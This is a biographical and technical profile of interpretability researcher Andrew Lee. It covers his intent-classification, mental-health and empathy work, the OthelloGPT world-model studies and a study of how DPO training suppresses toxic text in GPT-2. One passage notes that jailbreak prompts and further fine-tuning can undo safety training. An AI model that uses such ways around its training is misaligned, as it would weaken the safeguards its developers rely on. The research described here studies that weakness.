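# Andrew Lee: from language research at Michigan to interpretability at Harvard

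## Dialogue systems, mental-health research and the doctorate at Michigan, 2013 to 2024

Andrew Lee is a machine-learning researcher who studies how language models work internally. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 2024 and then became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. His best-known work is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. This work includes a 2023 paper on how a small model trained on the board game Othello represents the board, and a 2024 paper on what changes inside a language model when it is trained to avoid toxic text. He is a different person from Andrew Y. Lee, a philosopher who writes about consciousness.

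Lee came to interpretability late. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Northwestern University in 2013 and a master's from Michigan in 2015. He wrote software at the Ford Motor Company from March 2016 to June 2017, then moved to Clinc, an Ann Arbor company that built virtual assistants for financial institutions. He was an engineer in Clinc's core AI research group and led a team there from June 2019 until August 2020, when he left to start his doctorate.

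Lee's doctoral adviser, and the only one named on the CV, was Rada Mihalcea, a professor at Michigan who works on natural language processing. Jonathan Kummerfeld was a co-author on the Clinc papers of 2019 and later on most of Lee's doctoral work about mental health. He was also a co-inventor on three patents for dialogue systems.

### Clinc and the queries an assistant should decline

A bank's automated assistant can carry out a fixed list of actions, such as moving money or reporting a balance. Engineers call each action an intent, and the assistant must first identify which intent a customer's sentence expresses. Customers don't know the list, so some of their sentences match no intent. Most earlier test sets left out such sentences. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set that includes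 them. Lee was the fifth of eleven authors, all at Clinc.

The dataset contains 23,700 short queries written by crowd workers. Of these, 22,500 fall under 150 intents in ten domains, and the other 1,200 are out of scope, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope queries were laborious to collect because even when the prompts aimed at topics outside the system's range, only about 69% of what the workers wrote matched none of the 150 intents.

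The classifiers were much better at recognising ordinary intents than at detecting out-of-scope queries. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, picked the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope queries. When trained with "out of scope" as a 151st class, it caught only 40.3% of the queries it should have declined. Using a threshold on the model's confidence instead raised that figure to 52.3%. More out-of-scope training examples (250 instead of 100) helped most systems, and the best result, 66%, came from the toolkit Rasa, which was several points worse than BERT at recognising ordinary intents. Accuracy on in-scope queries was therefore a poor guide to how well a system detected out-of-scope ones, and even in the best case a third of the unanswerable queries would still have triggered an irrelevant action.

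### Micromodels

At Michigan, Lee turned to mental-health research, where a wrong classification can do more harm. In *Micromodels for Efficient, Explainable, and Reusable Systems*, Lee, An and colleagues (2021) set out to predict a person's mental-health status from their online posts in a way that a clinician could check. They split the classifier into about twenty small detectors, called micromodels, each of which looks for one linguistic behaviour. Some are based on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and others on cognitive distortions, the exaggerated patterns of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct.

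One distortion, which therapists call labeling, is attaching a negative label to oneself ("I'm a failure"). To detect it, the researchers first searched a depression forum on Reddit for sentences in which a first-person pronoun is the subject of a negative word. That rule is crude, so they used BERT to find other sentences close in meaning to the first batch, added the more unusual ones, and searched again, ending with a bank of 106 examples. A new sentence counts as labeling if its similarity to any of these exceeds 0.85. The method of collecting examples draws on data collection for dialogue systems, including work from Clinc.

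For a Twitter user with 3,000 tweets, the labeling detector marks each tweet 1 or 0, and an aggregator computes the share marked 1. The same is done for the other detectors. A final classifier, an explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each share and adds up the curves' values to classify the user. In the depression task, the curve for labeling rose sharply once the share passed roughly 0.75%, or about 23 of 3,000 tweets. A reader who doubts the result can see from the curve how much labeling contributed, then read the tweets the detector marked 1.

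This transparency came with little loss of accuracy. The test data covered 1,146 Twitter users whom the dataset's makers had labeled as having depression, having post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), or being controls. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Micromodels scored 0.936 at telling PTSD users from controls and 0.892 at telling depression from PTSD, the best figures in the comparison. They scored only 0.821 at telling depression from controls, while one earlier system scored 0.904. The same detectors, unchanged, then ranked third on average across three suicide-risk tasks on Reddit data.

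Lee and colleagues tested the system from end to end, but they acknowledge that they found it hard to test the detectors one by one. An explanation such as "this user often labels himself" is only as reliable as the labeling detector, and the paper gives no error rate for that detector.

The paper also raises a problem that recurs in Lee's later work. Researchers were already training small classifiers on the internal states of language models to see what linguistic information those states contained, a practice known as probing. Lee and colleagues objected that such analyses "do not explain how the models use their latent information". In 2021 they took this as a reason to build a transparent system from parts rather than examine an opaque one more closely.

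### Empathy without context

Two years later the micromodel was used to evaluate other people's systems. Because studies link a counsellor's empathy to treatment outcomes, researchers had begun to build models that score it. A leading one was EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues had published in 2020 with a dataset of posts by people seeking support and the replies they got. Annotators rated each reply for three kinds of empathetic communication: emotional reactions, interpretations (showing that one understands) and explorations (asking for more). They also marked the words that conveyed empathy.

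Whether a reply is empathetic depends on what it replies to. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) examined in two ways whether models that identify empathy take this context into account.

They began with a model that was not given the seeker's post, so it could not use context. It only measured how close each sentence of the reply was to known empathetic sentences. This model beat EPITOME at finding the words that carry emotional reactions, by 16.7 points on one measure (70.3 against 53.6) and by 4.3 on another, but was slightly worse at finding those that carry interpretations. It rated the level of empathy with higher accuracy on all three kinds but much lower F1 scores on two of them, probably because it did well on the most common rating and poorly on rarer ones. For some kinds of empathy, three stock sentences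 such as "I know how you feel" were enough to match or beat EPITOME at finding the words. The researchers picked those three by looking at test results, so that last finding may not carry over to other datasets.

A context-blind model's good performance shows that the benchmark can be passed without context, but not that EPITOME's model ignores context. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 casual conversations and 1,000 technical-support exchanges about the Ubuntu operating system, and inserted a stock phrase into a reply in each. EPITOME's model found emotional reactions in 997 of the casual conversations and 992 of the Ubuntu ones, and explorations in 969 and 994. It found interpretations in only 695 and 444, but the counts rose to 990 and 989 when the researchers always inserted "I feel the same way".

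The design assumes that the spliced replies are not empathetic. A human rater might have judged a few of them empathetic, but a few such cases could not account for the 99% figure. The study is also limited to one benchmark and one leading model. A follow-up, *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 21 systems that generate empathetic replies and found that studies of them tended to rely on a single empathy score that others could not reproduce.

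### Chess commentary and preference training at Meta

Lee worked in industry for three periods during the doctorate. The first was at Microsoft Research under Silviu-Petru Cucerzan, from May to August 2021, though Lee's CV lists no paper with Cucerzan. The other two were at Meta AI in New York, and each led to a preprint.

In 2022 he worked with Emily Dinan and Mike Lewis on the team that built Meta's AI player for the board game Diplomacy. Language models of the time wrote fluent chess commentary that had little to do with the position on the board, while chess engines could evaluate positions but not write about them. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) used tags to combine the two. They took 373,919 moves with comments by amateur players and extracted tags for what each comment conveyed, such as that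 the move was a blunder or that another move was better. They then trained a language model to write a comment given the position, the move and the tags. For new games, the engine Leela supplied the tags. Whether a move was tagged "good" or "blunder" depended on how much it lowered the chance of winning compared with the best available move. The language model could therefore write comments based on far better judgements than those of the amateurs whose comments it was trained on.

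Crowd workers who had passed a chess test preferred the system's commentary to that of an earlier system in 72% to 75% of comparisons. They preferred it to commentary from a model that saw the board but had no tags in only 54% to 59%. Each figure is based on 100 samples and has a standard error of about five points, so the evidence that the tags themselves help is weaker than the evidence for the system as a whole.

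One experiment in the paper is close to Lee's later work on interpretability. To find out why the model sometimes contradicted the board, Lee and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences such as "White's bishop on" and computed the probability it gave each of the 64 squares of coming next. They called the result the model's belief-state. A version that received a list of the pieces and their squares ranked a correct square first 80.6% of the time. A version that received only the history of moves did so 42.8% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing, so it had inferred part of the position from the moves. Oddly, the full system, with all its extra inputs, did worse (72.6%) than the version with the plain list of pieces. The experiment used the model's output to study its representation of the board, while the Othello paper of the next year looked for such a representation in the activations.

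In his second Meta internship, from May to October 2023, Lee worked with Jing Xu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston on training models on preferences. In this kind of training, developers show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust it towards the answer people preferred. The older approach trains a separate model to score answers and then applies a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need the scoring model. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a third method, the Pairwise Cringe Loss, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*.

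It builds on a loss for answers marked simply good or bad. The model trains on good answers in the ordinary way, which makes them more likely. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a bad answer, the method samples an alternative from the model's own top five predictions and trains the model to score the alternative above the bad token. The alternative guards against raising a rare or nonsensical token instead, which could happen if training only lowered the bad token's score.

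The new part is a gate that decides how hard to train on each pair. Define the margin as

M = log p(winner) − log p(loser),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The gate is

g = σ((b − M) / τ),

where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The whole loss for the pair gets multiplied by g. If the model already finds the winner far likelier, M is large, g is near zero, and the pair hardly counts. If the model prefers the loser, g is near one. The constant b sets the margin at which the gate stands half open, and τ sets how gradually it closes.

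Training can continue for a second round. The improved model writes four answers to each of a fresh set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair. The tests used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons won when training starts from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

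| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad Cringe Loss | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe Loss | 52.0 | 54.7 |

PPO scored 48.5. The paper's headline comparison is 54.7 against 50.2 for DPO, but much of that gap comes from the second round. With two rounds each, the difference is 1.1 points. The more robust result may be that a second round helps regardless of the loss. Lee examined DPO's internal effects in his 2024 paper on toxicity.

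### The turn in 2023 and the dissertation

Around the same time, Mihalcea's group at Michigan was asking what a doctoral student in language processing should still work on, now that large models seemed to do everything. The answer was a paper by 22 authors, including Lee, that began as ideas on sticky notes. Lee (2026), in *Publications*, still lists it under its first title, which begins *A PhD Student's Perspective on Research in NLP*. *Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023), as it was later titled, sets out 45 research directions, chosen partly because a university lab could afford them, in fourteen areas, including interpretability. The interpretability section separates probing, which is used to find what features a model has learned, from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm behind the model's decision. Small groups of students drafted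 the themes and many people revised them, so it is unclear whether the distinction was Lee's.

Lee defended his dissertation, *Interpretability, Controllability, and Expressivity in the Age of Language Models*, on 14 June 2024, with Mihalcea as chair. The public announcement lists no other committee members. The thesis presents his work in reverse order. The first half argues that language models contain many representations that people can interpret, and that these have "a causal role for the model's predictions", meaning that changing a representation predictably changes the output. The second half covers his earlier systems for bringing expert knowledge into language models, in healthcare and in games, with micromodels as the example.

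### Transformers, probes and interventions

What that claim means, and how one would test it, depends on how these models are built. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer updates the stream x at each token in two steps:

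x ← x + attention(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head computes a query from the current token's stream, and a key and a value from the stream of every token up to and including the current one. It scores the query against each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted mix of values into the current token's stream. After "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and", a head might carry information about Curie forward to where the model has to predict a pronoun. The second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into a probability for every possible next token.

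Every layer reads from the residual stream, so researchers look there for what the model has computed so far. Their usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on vectors from the stream. They run many texts through the model, save the stream's vector x at some layer for each text, and label it with a property, such as whether a film review is favourable. They fit a vector w and a number c so that σ(w·x + c) predicts the label for reviews not used in training. If this works, favourable and unfavourable reviews lie on different sides along the direction w. When a model encodes a concept as a direction in this way, researchers call it a linear representation.

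A high probe score does not show that the model uses that direction. This was the complaint in the micromodels paper. Because the probe was trained separately on its own labels, it may have picked up information in the stream that no later layer uses, or a different property correlated with the labelled one, such as the length of the review.

Researchers have to intervene to settle the matter. They add a multiple of w to the stream in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers finish, and check the output. If a push towards "unfavourable" makes the model continue a glowing review with complaints, and an equally large push in a random direction does not, then the output depends on the probe's direction, and the probe has found more than a correlation. A push that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because it may have been too small, or the model may also store the information somewhere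 the push did not reach.

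## Board states inside OthelloGPT, 2023 to 2026

Lee's first interpretability paper built on *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a Harvard study whose authors included Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. The team wanted to know what a model learns when its only task is to continue sequences. It might memorise surface statistics, or it might build an internal representation of whatever produced the sequences, which researchers call a world model. The team tested this with the board game Othello, whose board is a small world with known rules and which has far too many possible games to memorise.

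In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT, the model that Li and colleagues trained, is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "C5, E6". It never received a board or the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the result.

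They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than probes of an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. They concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board and uses the representation, but that it is "nonlinear in an essential way".

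### Mine, yours and empty

That conclusion counted against the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis matters in practice because, if a concept is a direction in the residual stream, interpretability researchers can split a reading of it into one contribution from each earlier component and trace which attention heads and MLP layers wrote it.

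Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) re-examined the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and found that the problem was the labels. OthelloGPT encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine" if it belongs to that player and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

At the start of a game, D5 holds a white disc. Black opens with C5, which captures that disc and turns it black. White replies with E6, which captures a different disc and leaves D5 black.

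| Position | Disc on D5 | Whose turn | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | Black | White | Yours |
| After White plays E6 | Black | Black | Mine |

The network's representation of the disc has switched to the opposite direction, even though the disc has not changed. A linear probe for "black" needs one direction that gives a high score in both rows, and no such direction exists.

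A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then the product m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + k. The two black cases (m and t both +1, or both −1) require a + b + k and −a − b + k to be positive. Adding these gives k > 0. The two white cases require a − b + k and −a + b + k to be negative, which gives k < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the non-linear probes of 2022 succeeded.

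Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with black and white labels, on which non-linear probes reached 98.7%. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would also score roughly 75%, because squares are empty about 53% of the time and guessing would get half of the other 47% right.

To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues then added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They tested this in 1,000 positions, counting as errors the legal moves on the edited board that the model missed and the illegal ones it predicted. Without any intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors relative to the edited board. The earlier method, which needed several rounds of gradient descent through a non-linear probe, reduced this to 0.12, and addition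 reduced it to 0.10. When erasing a disc, addition left 0.02 errors and the gradient method left 0.11. Changing only a few layers was not enough, perhaps because later layers could still use information that earlier ones had written. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes separately and also got near-perfect edits from their directions.

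### How the network computes the board

Because the board was now a set of directions, Lee could look for the model components that wrote them. Empty squares were the easiest case, since a square never becomes empty again after it is played. Attention heads in the first layer copy the played moves to later positions in the sequence. For each move, they write a vector that points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads acted and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the relative labels.

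Lee also found a direction for "flipped", meaning that the latest move had captured the disc on a square. Linear probes detected flipped squares with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to 97%. When Lee subtracted the direction for a flipped square, the model's predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the direction affects the output, although this edit worked less well than the ones above.

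The flipped direction was a surprise. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, which requires knowing which discs were flipped. OthelloGPT can't work this way because it has only eight layers, and updating the board once per layer would take up to 60. Nanda and colleagues treated the flipped direction as a clue to how the network computes the board, and left the rest of the computation unexplained.

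Another result complicated the idea that the network computes the board before the legal moves. Lee recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which predictions decoded from the model contained exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct predictions sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when Lee required the probes to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

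Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal, so a shortcut could predict legal moves well without the full board. Yet edits to the model's internal board state still worked after move 30, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. The paper proposes that OthelloGPT contains several circuits for the same task, but leaves open the possibility that early layers make a rough prediction and later ones refine it using the board.

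The paper lists Nanda and Lee as equal contributors. According to its statement of contributions, Nanda discovered the relative-colour representation, showed that adding vectors was enough to intervene, and led an early version of the experiments and write-up. Lee ran all the experiments in the paper, led the final write-up, and discovered the flipped direction and the results on empty squares and multiple circuits. Wattenberg helped with editing. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at BlackboxNLP 2023, a workshop on interpreting language models.

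The paper presents the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A network that has to find legal moves for each side in turn has more use for "mine" and "yours" than for "black" and "white", the obvious categories to a person looking at a board. Wattenberg contributed an analogy from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on which concept the researcher had in mind. This also makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute, since a linear probe may fail only because nobody has tried the right labels.

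### World model or bag of heuristics

The strongest later criticism came from a project in Nanda's own training programme. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) reported evidence that the network computes the board through many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. Under one such rule, roughly, if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The project also examined how the network gets from the board to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT has no compact algorithm, although they could not rule one out.

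Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that an eight-layer transformer may have no better option. Working out which discs a move flips requires knowing who owned them, which depends on earlier flips. But the network finishes computing an earlier board too late to use it in computing the current one, so it has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary program also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks when all its steps run in parallel. One reply agreed that OthelloGPT may be close to the best its architecture allows.

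The criticism is mostly about how the network computes the board. It does not overturn the finding that the network represents the board and that changing this representation changes the moves. Whether this counts as a "world model" depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed that a simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activations. To rule out trivial cases, they added that the state should be harder to read from the input or the output, and that it should causally affect what the network does. By their definition, good performance isn't enough, because a lookup table could play perfect tic-tac-toe without any model of the game. They also accept that OthelloGPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its world model.

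Their definition covers only the current state of the world, not how actions change it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed why this omission matters, using agents that control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. In one test they used the true state as the representation and added noise only to the predicted effects of actions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the agent's performance fell. They did not test OthelloGPT, but the same limit applies to its probes, which show that the network represents the current board but not that it could simulate the next one.

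In the comments on his original 2023 post, *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, Nanda wrote that OthelloGPT is clear evidence that a model can form a world model, but that whether this happens in practice is "a whole other question". The network is small and has only one task, so it can use nearly all of its capacity to represent the board. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games seemed to represent the board much less well. One commenter argued that this is to be expected, since a model trained to play well needs only the parts of the board that affect good play.

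### Training a world model on purpose

OthelloGPT's world model was a by-product of training. Lee later studied what happens when researchers train one deliberately. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Conklin, Leslie and Lee, 2025) used Rubik's Cubes, whose exact state a program can compute after every turn. It was a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

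Small transformers received a scrambled cube and had to produce the moves that solve it. One group trained only on example solutions, a second learned to predict the state of the cube before training on solutions, and a third learned both at once. All three then trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem, here eight, and training favours the attempts that score above their average.

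Learning to predict states improved accuracy on the ordinary 3×3×3 cube. After GRPO, accuracy was 16.9% for models trained on solutions alone, 27.9% for those trained on state prediction first, and 29.6% for those trained on both together. Probes also read the cube's state more accurately from the models that had learned to predict it, and interventions on that state steered their moves more reliably.

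The paper also claims that a better world model makes reinforcement learning more effective. To test this, Gupta and colleagues held the training on solutions fixed and varied only the amount of state prediction, which gave 41 models for each size of cube. On the smaller 2×2×2 cube, accuracy without state prediction was about 0.01% both before and after GRPO. With the most state prediction, GRPO raised accuracy from 12.9% to 37.7%. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80.

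On the 3×3×3 cube the evidence is weaker. The correlation was 0.35, rising to 0.84 when the researchers left out the models with the lowest probe accuracy. Even then, the differences in improvement were small. On the easier scrambles, GRPO raised accuracy by 6.4 points without any state prediction (from 12.1% to 18.5%) and by 6.1 points with the most (from 38.3% to 44.4%). State prediction made these models much better at solving cubes, but most of the benefit came before GRPO. Part of the 2×2×2 result also has a simpler explanation. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, GRPO provides no learning signal, so a model that starts near zero can hardly improve, however good its representations are.

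When a fixed amount of data was split between state prediction and solutions, giving an eighth to state prediction produced the best results in the longest training runs. Larger shares left too few examples for learning to solve the cube. Gupta and colleagues note that both cubes belong to one artificial family of tasks whose states are known exactly, and that natural language may behave differently.

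### Shared structure among the directions

In May 2026 Lee returned to OthelloGPT with Viégas and Wattenberg. By then researchers had found linear directions in language models for many concepts, including sentiment, refusal and, in Lee's own work, toxicity. They had also found concepts that a single direction describes poorly, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and the digits in a multiplication model that Lee had helped study. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the three asked whether the known directions in OthelloGPT might be parts of a more organised structure.

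Linear probes describe the board with 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. This description doesn't record that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" concern the same square, or that "D5 is mine" and "E6 is mine" share a label. Lee and colleagues used tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to encode structured objects. Each role (here a square) and each filler (here a label, which the paper calls a colour) has its own vector. Multiplying a role's vector by a filler's vector produces a matrix that binds the two, and the sum of these matrices over all 64 squares represents the board.

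The new probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each colour, and a linear map M that turns the residual stream h into a binding matrix B. Its score for square s having colour c is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h).

Multiplying B by the square's vector picks out what the matrix holds for that square, and multiplying the result by the colour's vector measures how well that colour fits. In the version that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, square vectors have 52 numbers and colour vectors have two. Two numbers are enough for three colours because only the differences between the three scores matter. One axis of the learned colour vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

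This probe reached 99% accuracy with fewer parameters than the linear ones. The linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304 parameters. The tensor product probe has 64 × 52 for the squares, 3 × 2 for the colours and 52 × 2 × 512 for the map, or 56,582 in all. Linear directions computed from its parameters closely match the linear probes that the researchers had trained separately. Interventions also produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, although the researchers searched over intervention strengths separately for each test position.

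The tensor product probe might need fewer parameters only because the 192 directions overlap a good deal, in which case any compression method would work. Eric Michaud suggested a test, and Lee compared the probe with the standard low-rank approximation of the linear probes, which keeps only their most important dimensions. With about the same number of parameters, the approximation reached 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because the researchers trained it for accuracy, whereas the approximation only compresses probes they had already trained. A low-rank probe trained from scratch might have come closer.

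The geometry test is more informative because the probe's design contains no information about which squares are neighbours. Lee and colleagues measured the similarity between the vectors for every pair of squares, then checked how well the squares' distance in rows and columns predicted that similarity. They ran the same test on two baseline probes. One learned from boards with randomly coloured squares. The other, which Andy Arditi suggested, learned from real Othello boards but with random vectors in place of OthelloGPT's activations.

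| Square vectors learned from | Variance explained by board distance (R²) |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, random vectors | 0.24 |
| Randomly coloured boards | 0.03 |

The 0.24 shows that some of the geometry comes from the game and the design of the probe. The rest of the 0.54 appears to come from OthelloGPT. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board. Li and colleagues had noticed a rough grid when they plotted their probes in 2022, but had not measured it against baselines like these.

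Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT stores the board as a tensor product, or that it has separate parts for squares and colours. With 64 numbers per square vector, the probe can give every square its own slot and only rewrites the linear probes in another form, so they used 52 for most of the analysis. The factors are also not unique, since a change to the map can cancel a change to the square vectors without affecting any score. The method works only when researchers know in advance what structure to look for, as they did here with squares and colours.

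## How preference training suppresses toxic text, 2024 and 2025

After the Othello study, Lee turned to what changes inside a language model when developers train it to avoid toxic text. In his dissertation abstract, he says that a deep understanding of a model's representations can be used to control what the model writes and to explain "what occurs during fine-tuning". Explaining fine-tuning mattered because researchers already knew that training of this kind is fragile. Some had found prompts, called jailbreaks, that draw unwanted text out of a trained model, and others had reversed the training by fine-tuning the model a little more. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside the model for an explanation of this fragility.

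Lee was the first author. His co-authors were Xiaoyan Bai and Itamar Pres, also at Michigan, and Mihalcea, Wattenberg and Kummerfeld. Kummerfeld had moved to the University of Sydney. The paper was given an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, which put it in the top 1.5% of submissions, according to Lee's CV.

### The DPO loss

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lee had compared with the Pairwise Cringe Loss at Meta. Before training starts, developers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For the preferred and the rejected continuation in each pair, DPO compares the probability that the model now gives with the probability that the reference gives:

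P = p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)

N = p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)

loss = −log σ(β (log P − log N))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Cringe Loss, and β (0.1 in these experiments) sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in P and N. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so P and N are both 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, log P − log N is log 4, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

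A continuation gets no credit for already being likely, because only changes from the reference model count. The reference model also limits how far the trained model drifts from its original behaviour. Other preference-training methods often do this with an explicit penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

### Key and value vectors

Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity mainly in the MLP layers. Leaving out constant terms, the output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

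MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = GELU(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, which stay fixed once training ends. The dot product x · k measures how well the residual stream x matches the key. The activation function, GELU, then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones to zero or just below it. The result, m, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of v the neuron adds to the stream.

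In 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues showed how to read a value vector as a list of words. The model scores each token by the dot product of the final stream with that token's own vector, e. Adding mv to the stream therefore multiplies the token's probability by exp(m × e · v), before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If e · v is 0.5 and the activation m is 2, the factor is about 2.7. Sorting the vocabulary by e · v shows which words the neuron promotes when it is active.

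### Finding the toxic vectors

The main experiments used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons in each. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. The probe classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge alone, because always answering "not toxic" would also score well if most comments were harmless. The researchers used the probe mainly to find the value vectors closest to its direction.

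Many of these vectors promote insults or obscenities. The closest match, neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", while one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". The researchers also used singular value decomposition to find the main directions that 128 toxic value vectors have in common.

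To test these directions, they subtracted each one from the stream at the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
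|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main direction of 128 toxic vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

The researchers scaled the subtractions to raise perplexity about as much as DPO did. At that strength, subtracting the probe direction alone achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is good evidence that the direction encodes toxicity, although the paper has no comparison with random directions. It is weaker evidence about how DPO works, because almost no computation remains after the last layer, so the subtraction lowers the scores of toxic words more or less directly.

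### Training without erasing

The researchers made their own preference pairs for DPO. They used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and GPT-2's ordinary continuations as the preferred answers. They generated the rejected answers with PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations during text generation to raise the score of a chosen classifier, in this case the toxicity probe. They made 24,576 pairs, and training stopped improving after about 6,700 of them.

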